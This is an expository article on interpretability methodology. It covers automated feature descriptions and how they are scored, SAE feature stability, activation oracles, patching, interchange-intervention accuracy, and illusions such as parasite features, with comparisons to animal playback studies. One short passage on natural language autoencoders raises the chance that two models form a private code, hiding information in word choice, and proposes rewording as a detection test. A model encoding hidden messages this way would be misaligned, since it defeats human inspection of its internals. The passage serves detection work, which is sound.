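A researcher who plays a call to learn its meaning can't know beforehand how it will affect the listeners. *Female harbor seal (Phoca vitulina) behavioral response to playbacks* describes an experiment in which humpbacks stopped singing and moved away when they heard recordings of other humpbacks' social sounds. A false alarm can interrupt feeding, and a call that attracts animals can waste their time or draw them towards a boat.

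*Bidirectional Interactions With Humpback Whale Singer Using Concrete Sound Elements* describes the precautions that researchers took off Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, in 2018. They stopped the boat 300 metres from the whale, turned off the engine and kept everyone out of the water. An observer watched for signs of disturbance, such as a change in the whale's breathing rate or movement away from the boat. Twain's forceful blows and her departure look much like these signs, although McCowan and colleagues treated them mainly as evidence about how engaged she was. Agreeing beforehand which signs will end a trial would protect the animals and stop researchers from deciding afterwards what a response meant.

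The Coller-Dolittle Prize requires non-invasive methods. It offers a grand prize of either US$500,000 in cash or a US$10 million investment for getting an animal to communicate with researchers without recognising that they are human. A program might do this by playing suitable recordings at the right moments, even if nobody knew what the recordings meant.

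## Does a feature's description predict when the feature is active?

A label like "Golden Gate Bridge" predicts which passages will activate a feature. This prediction is fairly easy to test, because an interpretability researcher can run the model on millions of passages and record exactly when the feature is active. A biologist who wants to know what prompts a call, by contrast, has to wait for an animal to make it.

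### Writing and scoring a description

To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and find the passages where the feature is most active. A person or a language model then writes a short description of what those passages have in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the use of a language model for this step in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Other researchers soon applied the same approach to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are too numerous to label by hand.

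The passages that suggested a description can't also confirm it, just as the words Ventris used to fix his sign values were no evidence for those values. Researchers therefore score descriptions on held-out text, usually in one of three ways, which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, define:

- In simulation, a second model reads only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each token (a word or word fragment). The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.
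- In detection, the second model judges which whole passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Bills and colleagues used simulation, which is slow because it needs a prediction for every token. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection and fuzzing together use about a fifth as many tokens as simulation. Their combined score correlates at 0.61 with the simulation score, so the two scores often rank descriptions differently.

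### Too broad and too narrow

Suppose a feature is active on the names of months, and most strongly on June, July and August. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, it is active on 1,000, or 1 per cent. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a description that fitted no tokens would still classify 99 per cent of them correctly. Researchers can instead measure precision, the share of tokens fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall, the share of tokens activating the feature that fit the description.

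Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, all of them names of months. The description "words about time" is too broad. If it fits 5,000 tokens, including those 1,000, its precision is 1,000/5,000, or 20 per cent, and its recall is 100 per cent. "Summer months" is too narrow. If it fits 250 tokens, all of which activate the feature, its precision is 100 per cent but its recall is 250/1,000, or 25 per cent.

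Suppose a researcher tests both descriptions on the 50 strongest activations and 50 random inactive tokens. The strongest activations are all on summer months, so both descriptions fit all 50. "Words about time" also fits 4,000 of the 99,000 inactive tokens, or about 4 per cent, so it would fit about two of the 50 in the test. Its precision therefore appears to be 50/52, or 96 per cent, while "summer months" appears perfect.

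| Tokens in the test | "Words about time": precision, recall | "Summer months": precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 20%, 100% | 100%, 25% |
| 50 strongest, 50 random inactive | 96%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 50 active at any strength, 50 random inactive | 96%, 100% | 100%, 25% |
| 50 active at any strength, 50 inactive words about time | 50%, 100% | 100%, 25% |

Including weak activations reveals the flaw in the narrow description but not in the broad one. To test the broad description, the researcher needs hard negatives, which are inactive examples that resemble the active ones, such as "Tuesday" or "yesterday". The researcher could in principle also correct the 96 per cent for the rarity of active tokens. But with only 50 random inactive tokens, there is about a 13 per cent chance that none is a word about time, which would leave nothing to correct.

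Some tests are even more lenient. *SAEExplainer* (2026) counts a description as faithful if examples written to fit it activate the feature more, on average, than neutral examples do. For a feature that is active on months, the description "words about time" would pass easily, because one in five of those words is a month.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that strong activations are easier to interpret, which is one reason to concentrate on them. Doing so is reasonable if the description states the restriction. In the example, "strongly active on summer months" would be true of the feature, but "active on summer months" leaves out three-quarters of what activates it.

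*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful test. One model writes each description from up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A different model then tests the description on examples from separate articles: up to 50 where the feature is active, drawn from across the range, 50 random ones where it is inactive, and up to 50 where it is inactive but a similar feature is active.

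### How good were GPT-4's best descriptions?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the descriptions from the OpenAI study for both kinds of error. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description.

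Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. One neuron, labelled "days of the week", was active on a sentence about Wednesday and on one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

The original scores did not reflect these errors because Bills and colleagues tested each description on only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but if one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing the mistake.

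Among the 300 neurons, a higher original score did not go with fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1). This is only weak evidence against the original score, because all 300 neurons had high scores that varied little.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their descriptions implied. If certain neurons represent years, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. GPT-4's descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which neurons mattered for these tasks.

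Vague wording made some descriptions hard to test. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron is active on "lasagne", it isn't clear whether that counts for or against the description.

These results are about single neurons in an old model, but the faults in the scoring method apply to any feature.

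### The meaning that changed with the dataset

Held-out text is a weak test if it comes from the same source as the text that suggested the description. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. The neuron's apparent meaning depended on the source of the sentences.

| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
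|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | They began with a date and reported an event |
| Novels | A character took out an object, such as a business card or walkie-talkie |

A researcher who had used only questions from Quora could have held back half of them, tested the description "questions about the meaning of songs" on that half and confirmed it, even though the description does not predict when the neuron is active on other text.

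The same was true of other neurons. The 25 neurons the researchers examined averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The researchers also tested random directions in BERT's activations, which there was no reason to expect would represent anything. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 82 per cent of the random directions and 80 per cent of the neurons, but for only 14 per cent of random sets of sentences.

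Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects, so they form clusters. The ten sentences farthest in any given direction often come from one cluster and share a subject. Sentences from Quora and from novels occupy different regions, so the farthest cluster in each dataset has a different subject. A striking pattern in the top examples therefore isn't good evidence that a neuron stands for anything, and the researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

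Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for individual SAE features are also unstable. They varied the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording. Individual scores changed, though average scores hardly did. With most scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. For simulation scores on one small model, the choice of examples accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent.

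Some of the differences in scores between datasets may be real, since a feature for computer code will look different on Wikipedia. But that can't explain why scores differed between two general collections of web text, or between two random draws from the same collection. A researcher who picks out a feature for its high score should at least check that the score stays high on a second draw.

### High scores without reading the description

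Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a rule could do at fuzzing if it ignored the description. Chen used data from Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests on GPT-2, the inactive examples had an average of 3.6 marked tokens and the active ones 1.9, because of how the software chose which tokens to mark.

A rule that only counted the marks got 96.9 per cent of the answers right, averaged over active and inactive examples. The language models that read both the descriptions and the passages got 83.8 per cent. The rule used the number of marks in the inactive examples, which Chen supplied, but a version without that information still got 90.5 per cent.

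The language models weren't necessarily counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the examples so that the marks didn't indicate the right answer, the score of the one original judge still available changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The problem is reading a score of 84 per cent as evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description scores higher. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on random networks can get similar scores, which is another reason for caution about the raw numbers. Chen doesn't claim, however, that published rankings of features are wrong.

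A better comparison is to give the judge a different feature's description. Chen did this on ordinary web text, cut at random points so that a token's position gave no clue about the activation. The judge was a commercial model called Jev. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual activations when it had the right description and 0.01 when it had the wrong one. The right descriptions evidently contained information about when the features were active, though they left most of the variation unexplained.

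### One description, many features

Even an accurate description may fail to single out a feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found only 235 different labels among 722 SAE features that human experts had described, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. The experts' notes show that these features were not all alike, since one was active in algebra and another in scientific writing.

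The usual scores can't detect this, because each score covers a single feature. McCann proposes testing each description against similar features. Suppose one feature is active on plural nouns in algebra and another on plural nouns in chemistry. A judge sees one passage that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and has to pick the passage that better fits the first feature's description. The judge would be right about half the time if the description were "plural nouns", and nearly always if it were "plural nouns in algebra".

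McCann also suggests a correction that needs less computation, which is to divide a description's score by the number of features that share that description. This seems too crude, because it would cut the score of "plural nouns" to less than a hundredth of its original value even for a feature that is active on all plural nouns.

The 82.1 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to SAE features in general. Most of the common labels are about singular and plural words, presumably because of what the original study investigated. The features also come from two models and many layers, and features that do the same job in different layers can reasonably share a label. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but didn't test any.

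Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) include McCann's test in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies. They regard a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence and correct predictions on unseen examples as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they require hard negatives, counterexamples and a description that separates the feature from similar ones.

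Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic descriptions are usually too broad. To correct this, they look for hard negatives, which are sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive.

Researchers had been identifying "reasoning features" by comparing text that works through a problem with ordinary text. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) tested candidate features by adding words typical of reasoning, such as "let" and "wait", to ordinary sentences that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active. These features might also respond to reasoning, but the original comparison can't show that, because the reasoning texts were full of the same words.

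### Do two SAEs find the same features?

All these tests check whether a feature's description is right, but they take the feature itself as given. The features come from an SAE, whose training starts from random numbers. If a second SAE trained from different random numbers (a different "seed") produces different features, there is reason to doubt that the first set were parts of the model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another, as measured by cosine similarity. This is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the toy layer with two neurons, A = (1, 0) and C = (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that rebuilds the activations each had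 a similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart's. This standard is demanding in a real layer because two random directions among thousands of neurons are almost always close to right angles.

By this measure, two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, while two trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

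Features that recurred had better descriptions on average, but some that didn't recur also had very good ones. The description "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865 in detection, although the feature's nearest counterpart in the second SAE was almost unrelated to it. A description can therefore predict a feature's activity well even when another run of the same training would not have produced the feature.

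Later work makes this look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Using the same cut-off of 0.7, they found that a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs on average. Most features reappeared in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none. The 75 per cent average is consistent with the lower figures from earlier work, because the model and the SAEs were smaller and overlap tends to fall as SAEs grow.

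The features that almost never reappeared also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of these as of the stable features, to allow for how rarely they were active, but this still did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions. The descriptions of these features were also more often about fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

As a group, these unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every SAE, so they were not just noise. Two people can draw grid lines on a town map at different angles and still locate every house, though neither set of lines is part of the town. Similarly, several SAEs may find the same region of a model's activations and divide it up along different directions.

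SAEs learn more consistent features when they are trained on more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data rebuilt the activations almost as well, so accurate rebuilding doesn't show that an SAE has settled on particular features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features eventually converge under certain assumptions, including that one dictionary is better than all others. The XOR network lacked this identifiability.

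Whether a feature recurs across SAEs doesn't establish whether it belongs to the model or only to the dictionary. A feature might recur because every SAE has the same bias toward few active features, and one that doesn't recur may still be a direction that its description fits. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model really uses. That seems right for the dictionary as a whole but too pessimistic about the features that appear in nearly every run, because their recurrence at least rules out the accidents of one starting point.

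### Describing activations in plain English

An SAE can describe an activation only in terms of the features in its dictionary. Some newer tools answer questions about activations in ordinary English. A researcher copies activations from the model under study into a second language model, which has been trained on example questions with known answers. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained general-purpose versions, which they called activation oracles.

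The second model may fill in a description from its own training instead of from the first model's activations. Suppose the first model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the second model describes the activations as representing Paris. It may have decoded Paris from the activations, or it may have decoded only the tower and added the city from its own training. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could first retrain only the first model to place the tower in Rome. If the second model then outputs "Rome", the answer must have come from the activations.

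Also in 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues found that systems with no access to the model's internals could often match such tools on existing tests. In controlled experiments, the tools' descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew rather than what the model under study knew. More encouragingly, Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles could recover facts that further training had put into a model, even when those facts appeared nowhere in the text the model was reading. That is much harder to explain as guesswork, though it doesn't show which of an oracle's other answers are guesses.

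Two controls test different things. Suppose a tool answers 80 per cent of questions correctly from a model's activations on the relevant passage and 30 per cent from its activations on an unrelated one. The gap shows that the tool is using the activations. But if an ordinary language model that reads only the passage gets 75 per cent, the tool has revealed little about the model being studied that couldn't be worked out from the passage.

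In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. If the rebuilt version is accurate, the description must contain information about the original. But the description could still be false, because the two models might develop a private code in which, for example, a remark about the weather means that the passage is in French. A researcher could test for this by rewording the description without changing its meaning. If the second model could no longer rebuild the activation, the information was in the choice of words and not in their English meaning.

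## What does changing a model's internal state prove?

A description can predict exactly when a feature is active even if that feature has no effect on the rest of the model. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers change it while the model is running and see whether the output changes. This test, called a causal intervention, is the most powerful one available in any of the three fields, but researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion from a successful one.

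### Ablation, steering and patching

Suppose the toy layer with two neurons computes (5, 5) on some input, and a researcher is studying the feature C = (0.6, 0.8). The strength of C in this activation is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8, or 7. The researcher can change it in three main ways, then let the model continue from the new activation:

| Method | What the researcher does | New activation |
|---|---|---|
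| Ablation | Removes the feature by subtracting 7 × C | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Steering | Adds more of the feature, here 2 × C | (6.2, 6.6) |
| Activation patching | Gives the feature the strength it has on another input, here 8 | (5.6, 5.8) |

If ablating a feature stops some behaviour, the behaviour probably depended on that feature for those inputs. If nothing changes, the model may have a backup, like the second "A or B" neuron in the XOR network. Steering can show that strengthening the feature produces the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces it that way.

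Researchers can also patch a whole component of a model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that can output the city a landmark is in. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling locations.

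Editing a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs extra care because the SAE doesn't rebuild activations exactly. Suppose the real activation is (3, 4.5) and the SAE rebuilds it as 5 × C, or (3, 4). If a researcher turns C off and inserts the SAE's version, the result is (0, 0), which also removes the 0.5 that the SAE missed. Subtracting 5 × C from the real activation instead gives (0, 0.5), which changes only the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the first method mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the SAE's error. They also list controls, including other edits of the same size and checks on behaviour that should stay the same.

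### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching can also test a claim about how a model works. Most people add two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, carrying a 1 if needed, and then adding the tens digits. A language model that adds correctly might use this method or a quite different one.

Under an approach called causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on both give matching results. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If we replace the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the algorithm gives 81. If some feature of the network represents the carry, copying that feature's value from a run on the second sum into a run on the first should make the network output 81 too. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) mentions earlier uses of the approach on weather patterns and human brains.

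Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (1/N) Σₙ 1[network(bₙ ← sₙ) = algorithm(bₙ ← sₙ)]

N is the number of pairs, bₙ is the input being run (the base) and sₙ is the input that supplies the new value (the source). The arrow stands for the swap, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. If the outputs match for 170 of 200 pairs, the IIA is 85 per cent.

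This score has to be compared with that of a patch that does nothing. If half of the pairs have the same carry in both sums, swapping the carries shouldn't change their answers, so a patch that does nothing would score 50 per cent in a model that adds correctly.

Researchers usually don't know in advance which feature to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training a direction in the activations until patching along it gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure the IIA on new pairs.

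### When any network matches any algorithm

In its usual form, DAS can only rotate the axes along which it describes the activations. This is a strong restriction, and some information in a network may not lie along any straight direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping between network and algorithm can be any reversible function. They proved that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm, given five assumptions:

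- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second assumption is especially important. If every input leaves a unique trace in the activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the base and the source, look up what the algorithm would output, and insert an activation that produces it. The mapping then contains the algorithm, even if the network doesn't. A decipherer who can assign any value to each sign has the same kind of freedom.

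Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried this on Pythia language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names, then picks one. With a flexible mapping, the IIA was 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

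Flexible mappings can also hide where a computation happens. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear mappings, which only rotated the axes, scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference suggested where the network stored the comparisons, but a flexible mapping scored nearly perfectly in every layer.

Allowing only linear mappings makes the test more informative. On the names task, the IIA of linear mappings rose as the model was trained, much as the model's own performance did. Testing the mapping on data it wasn't trained on also helps. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that training on some examples can produce a mapping that works on new ones.

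Neither restriction comes from causal abstraction itself. A linear mapping is appropriate only if the network stores the information linearly, which researchers often want to find out. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case, and weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity if there is no good reason to assume linearity.

### A perfect score from a route the network never uses

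Even patching along a single direction can mislead. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. On an input x, its hidden state is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 2·h₂ + h₃

The first neuron, h₁, varies with the input but has no path to the output. The second, h₂, has a path to the output but is zero on every real input. On real inputs, the output therefore depends only on the third neuron.

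Suppose we patch from a run on x = 1 into a run on x = −1, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source state, (1, 0, 1), has strength 1/√2 along v, and the base state, (−1, 0, −1), has strength −1/√2. The difference is √2, so we add √2 × v, or (1, 1, 0), to the base state. That gives (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = +1. The patch flips the output from −1 to +1, as if it had changed the network's record of the input.

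| Direction patched | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₁ alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₂ alone | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together, along v | (0, 1, −1) | +1 |
| h₃ alone | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |

Patching h₁ alone doesn't change the output because the output doesn't depend on h₁, and patching h₂ alone doesn't change it because h₂ is zero in both runs. Patching along v takes the difference in h₁ between the two inputs and writes part of it into h₂, which does affect the output. The patch therefore works through a pathway that the unpatched model doesn't use to distinguish these inputs.

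For any pair of inputs, patching from x′ into x gives the state ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′. The IIA is therefore 100 per cent, even though the route carries no information when the network runs normally.

### The same problem in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Earlier research had traced how the model predicts "Mary" as the next word. Some components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and components in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. Layer 8 also has an MLP block, which seemed to contribute very little.

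They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They then measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 per cent means that the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and a larger reduction means that it prefers the wrong one.

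| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction behaves like v in the tiny network. It loses most of its effect when the part of it with no path to the output is removed, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect in both tests.

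Disconnected directions are easy to find in an MLP. This one computes 3,072 numbers and reduces them to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything that follows. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that such directions needn't reflect anything the MLP has learned.

Changing the weights of a single layer can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this doesn't prove that the layer stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in many layers of GPT-2 XL, such edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction that relies heavily on a disconnected part. This would explain why an earlier study found that edits worked even in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored.

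### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as real discoveries about how networks represent information.

Their best argument is that the tiny network has more than one correct description. Since 2·h₂ equals (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), we can write the output as

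y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

On a real input, this equals x − x + x. Patching along v changes only the first x, which gives x′ − x + x = x′. On this description, the patch has changed one of two signals that normally cancel out, rather than created a new route.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of description is artificial in the tiny network, but they argue that in a real model, the alternative description would have to mix the activations of components that do different jobs. They also think many strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly. Both points are plausible reasons to prefer one description, but they don't prove the other wrong.

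Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it would reject even h₃. In the tiny network, only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output. The part of h₃'s direction that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with this part keeps only 20 per cent of the effect.

That calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length 1. If we rescale the vector, the patched state is (−1, 0.8, −0.6) and the output is +1, so h₃ keeps its full effect. But v does too, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network. In GPT-2, 768 dimensions of the MLP can affect the output, so two directions can still differ after their disconnected parts are removed.

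Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a null result. They note that the preference measure can change a lot without any change in behaviour. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, the measure falls by about half. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such an effect still matters because several components usually share a job, and three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

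The two groups' findings are fairly similar. Both found that patching the residual stream changed the answer in 70 to 75 per cent of cases, and that patching the MLP rarely did. A researcher who checked the answers would probably not have been misled by patching this MLP. But a misleading patch can also score perfectly, as it did in the tiny network, and calling that result a discovery doesn't make it evidence about which route the network normally uses.

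### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a broader version of the problem in *Parasite Features*. They start with an ordinary English model in which some direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then imagine adding a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and whose output the rest of the model doesn't use. The model's behaviour stays exactly the same, but patching along a direction halfway between the neuron and the verb direction can now make the subject's gender control the verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

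This is called a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. In the tiny network, h₁ has no path to the output and h₂ is always zero, but a parasite feature requires neither condition. For example, a real model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the verb direction all the time.

The details depend on the type of mapping. If b and s are the base and source states, patching with a linear mapping gives

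new state = b + [r · (s − b)] w

where r is the direction that the patch reads from and w is the direction that it writes to. In ordinary patching, r and w are the same. A more general linear mapping lets them differ, as long as r · w = 1, so a patch can read one thing, amplify it and write it somewhere else.

Suppose sums with a carry lie within 0.1 of +1 along one direction in the model's internal state, and sums without a carry lie within 0.1 of −1. Suppose also that the model's answer changes by ten once the state moves 4 units along a second direction. If a patch moves the state along the second direction by ten times the difference between two sums on the first, patches between the groups move it by at least 18 units and always change the answer. Patches within a group move it by at most 2 units, so they never change the answer. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is perfect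 even if the two directions are unrelated.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a mapping exists whenever the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within them. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments they used a rotation followed by an adjustable linear step in just two dimensions, and it found parasites in every task they tried:

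- In Pythia-1B, the gender of a singular subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.
- In Llama 3.1 8B, patching a supposed carry feature changed the answers to sums by ten, as the algorithm predicts.
- In the same model, whether a sentence was about food or entertainment controlled whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. On words held back from training, patching made the target answer 37 times more probable relative to the other.

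The gender result is clearly spurious, since no competent model of English would work that way. The carry result is harder to judge, because a carry should change the answer by ten. The best evidence against it is that the same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. No method of addition would need all those features, so finding the one for ten is only weak evidence that the model uses it.

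Sutter, Yao and colleagues propose two further checks, the first of which is to ablate the feature. Llama got 98.8 per cent of its sums right without the two dimensions that the mapping found, compared with 99.1 per cent normally and about 99.1 per cent after random pairs of dimensions were ablated. The model therefore hardly needs the supposed carry feature, although a backup mechanism could have taken over.

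The second is to move the state to points across the two-dimensional plane and record the output at each. For a genuine feature (whether the subject is singular or plural), sentences with singular subjects lay in the part of the plane that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the part that produces plural verbs. For the parasites, all the real inputs lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

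These checks are useful, but the definition of a parasite is still loose. A parasite has to link two causally independent directions, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to define inside a network. They also note that finding a parasite doesn't rule out a real carry feature, which the model might store non-linearly.

### Does the signal normally travel that way?

Editing a model is much like playing recorded calls to animals, but the researcher has far more control. An edit can be repeated exactly on thousands of prompts without the model getting used to it, and the researcher can run every comparison, such as an edit of the same size in a random direction. But an edit can put a model into a state that it never enters by itself, whereas a recorded alarm call is a sound that monkeys hear in ordinary life. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent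 representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention experiments that multiplied features by up to 15.

A patch can put a model in an unnatural state even when every number in the patch comes from a real run. Suppose a model's real activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues tested three common types of intervention and found that all three produced states unlike the model's natural ones.

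States that no real input produces are often harmless. When we patched h₃ in the tiny network, the state became (−1, 0, 1), which no real input produces because real inputs always make h₁ and h₃ equal. The mismatch has no effect because nothing else in the network depends on h₁. The state (0, 1, −1) is a problem because h₂ does affect the output. Grant and colleagues suggest training interventions to keep the model closer to its natural states, and this didn't reduce accuracy in a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). But staying close to natural states may not expose a parasite, which can move the model into a state that it normally reaches on other inputs.

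A more direct check is to ask whether the signal normally takes the route that the patch uses:

1. Run the model normally on the base and the source, and measure how much each later pathway contributes to the difference between the outputs.
2. Patch the base run and measure the same contributions.
3. See whether the same pathways carry the change in both cases.

In the tiny network, the outputs for −1 and +1 normally differ by 2, and all of that difference comes through h₃. Patching along v also changes the output by 2, but entirely through h₂. The patch along v therefore fails the check, while patching h₃ passes.

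The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also does well. Makelov and colleagues found that the components that detect the repeated name write to it. It closely matches the direction that the components that copy the other name are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They recommend patching the residual stream where possible, because everything computed earlier at that position has to pass through it.

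To detect a parasite, the researcher has to check what normally moves the model's internal state along the verb direction. Showing that the model normally uses this pathway isn't enough, because the verb direction is active in every sentence. If changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt has no effect on the verb direction, a patch that lets gender control the verb has created a link that the model doesn't normally have.

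Failing the check doesn't prove a pathway is useless. It might be a backup that activates only when the main one fails. And in a large model, the contributions of different pathways can be hard to separate, because later layers combine them non-linearly.

### Why an effect doesn't confirm a label

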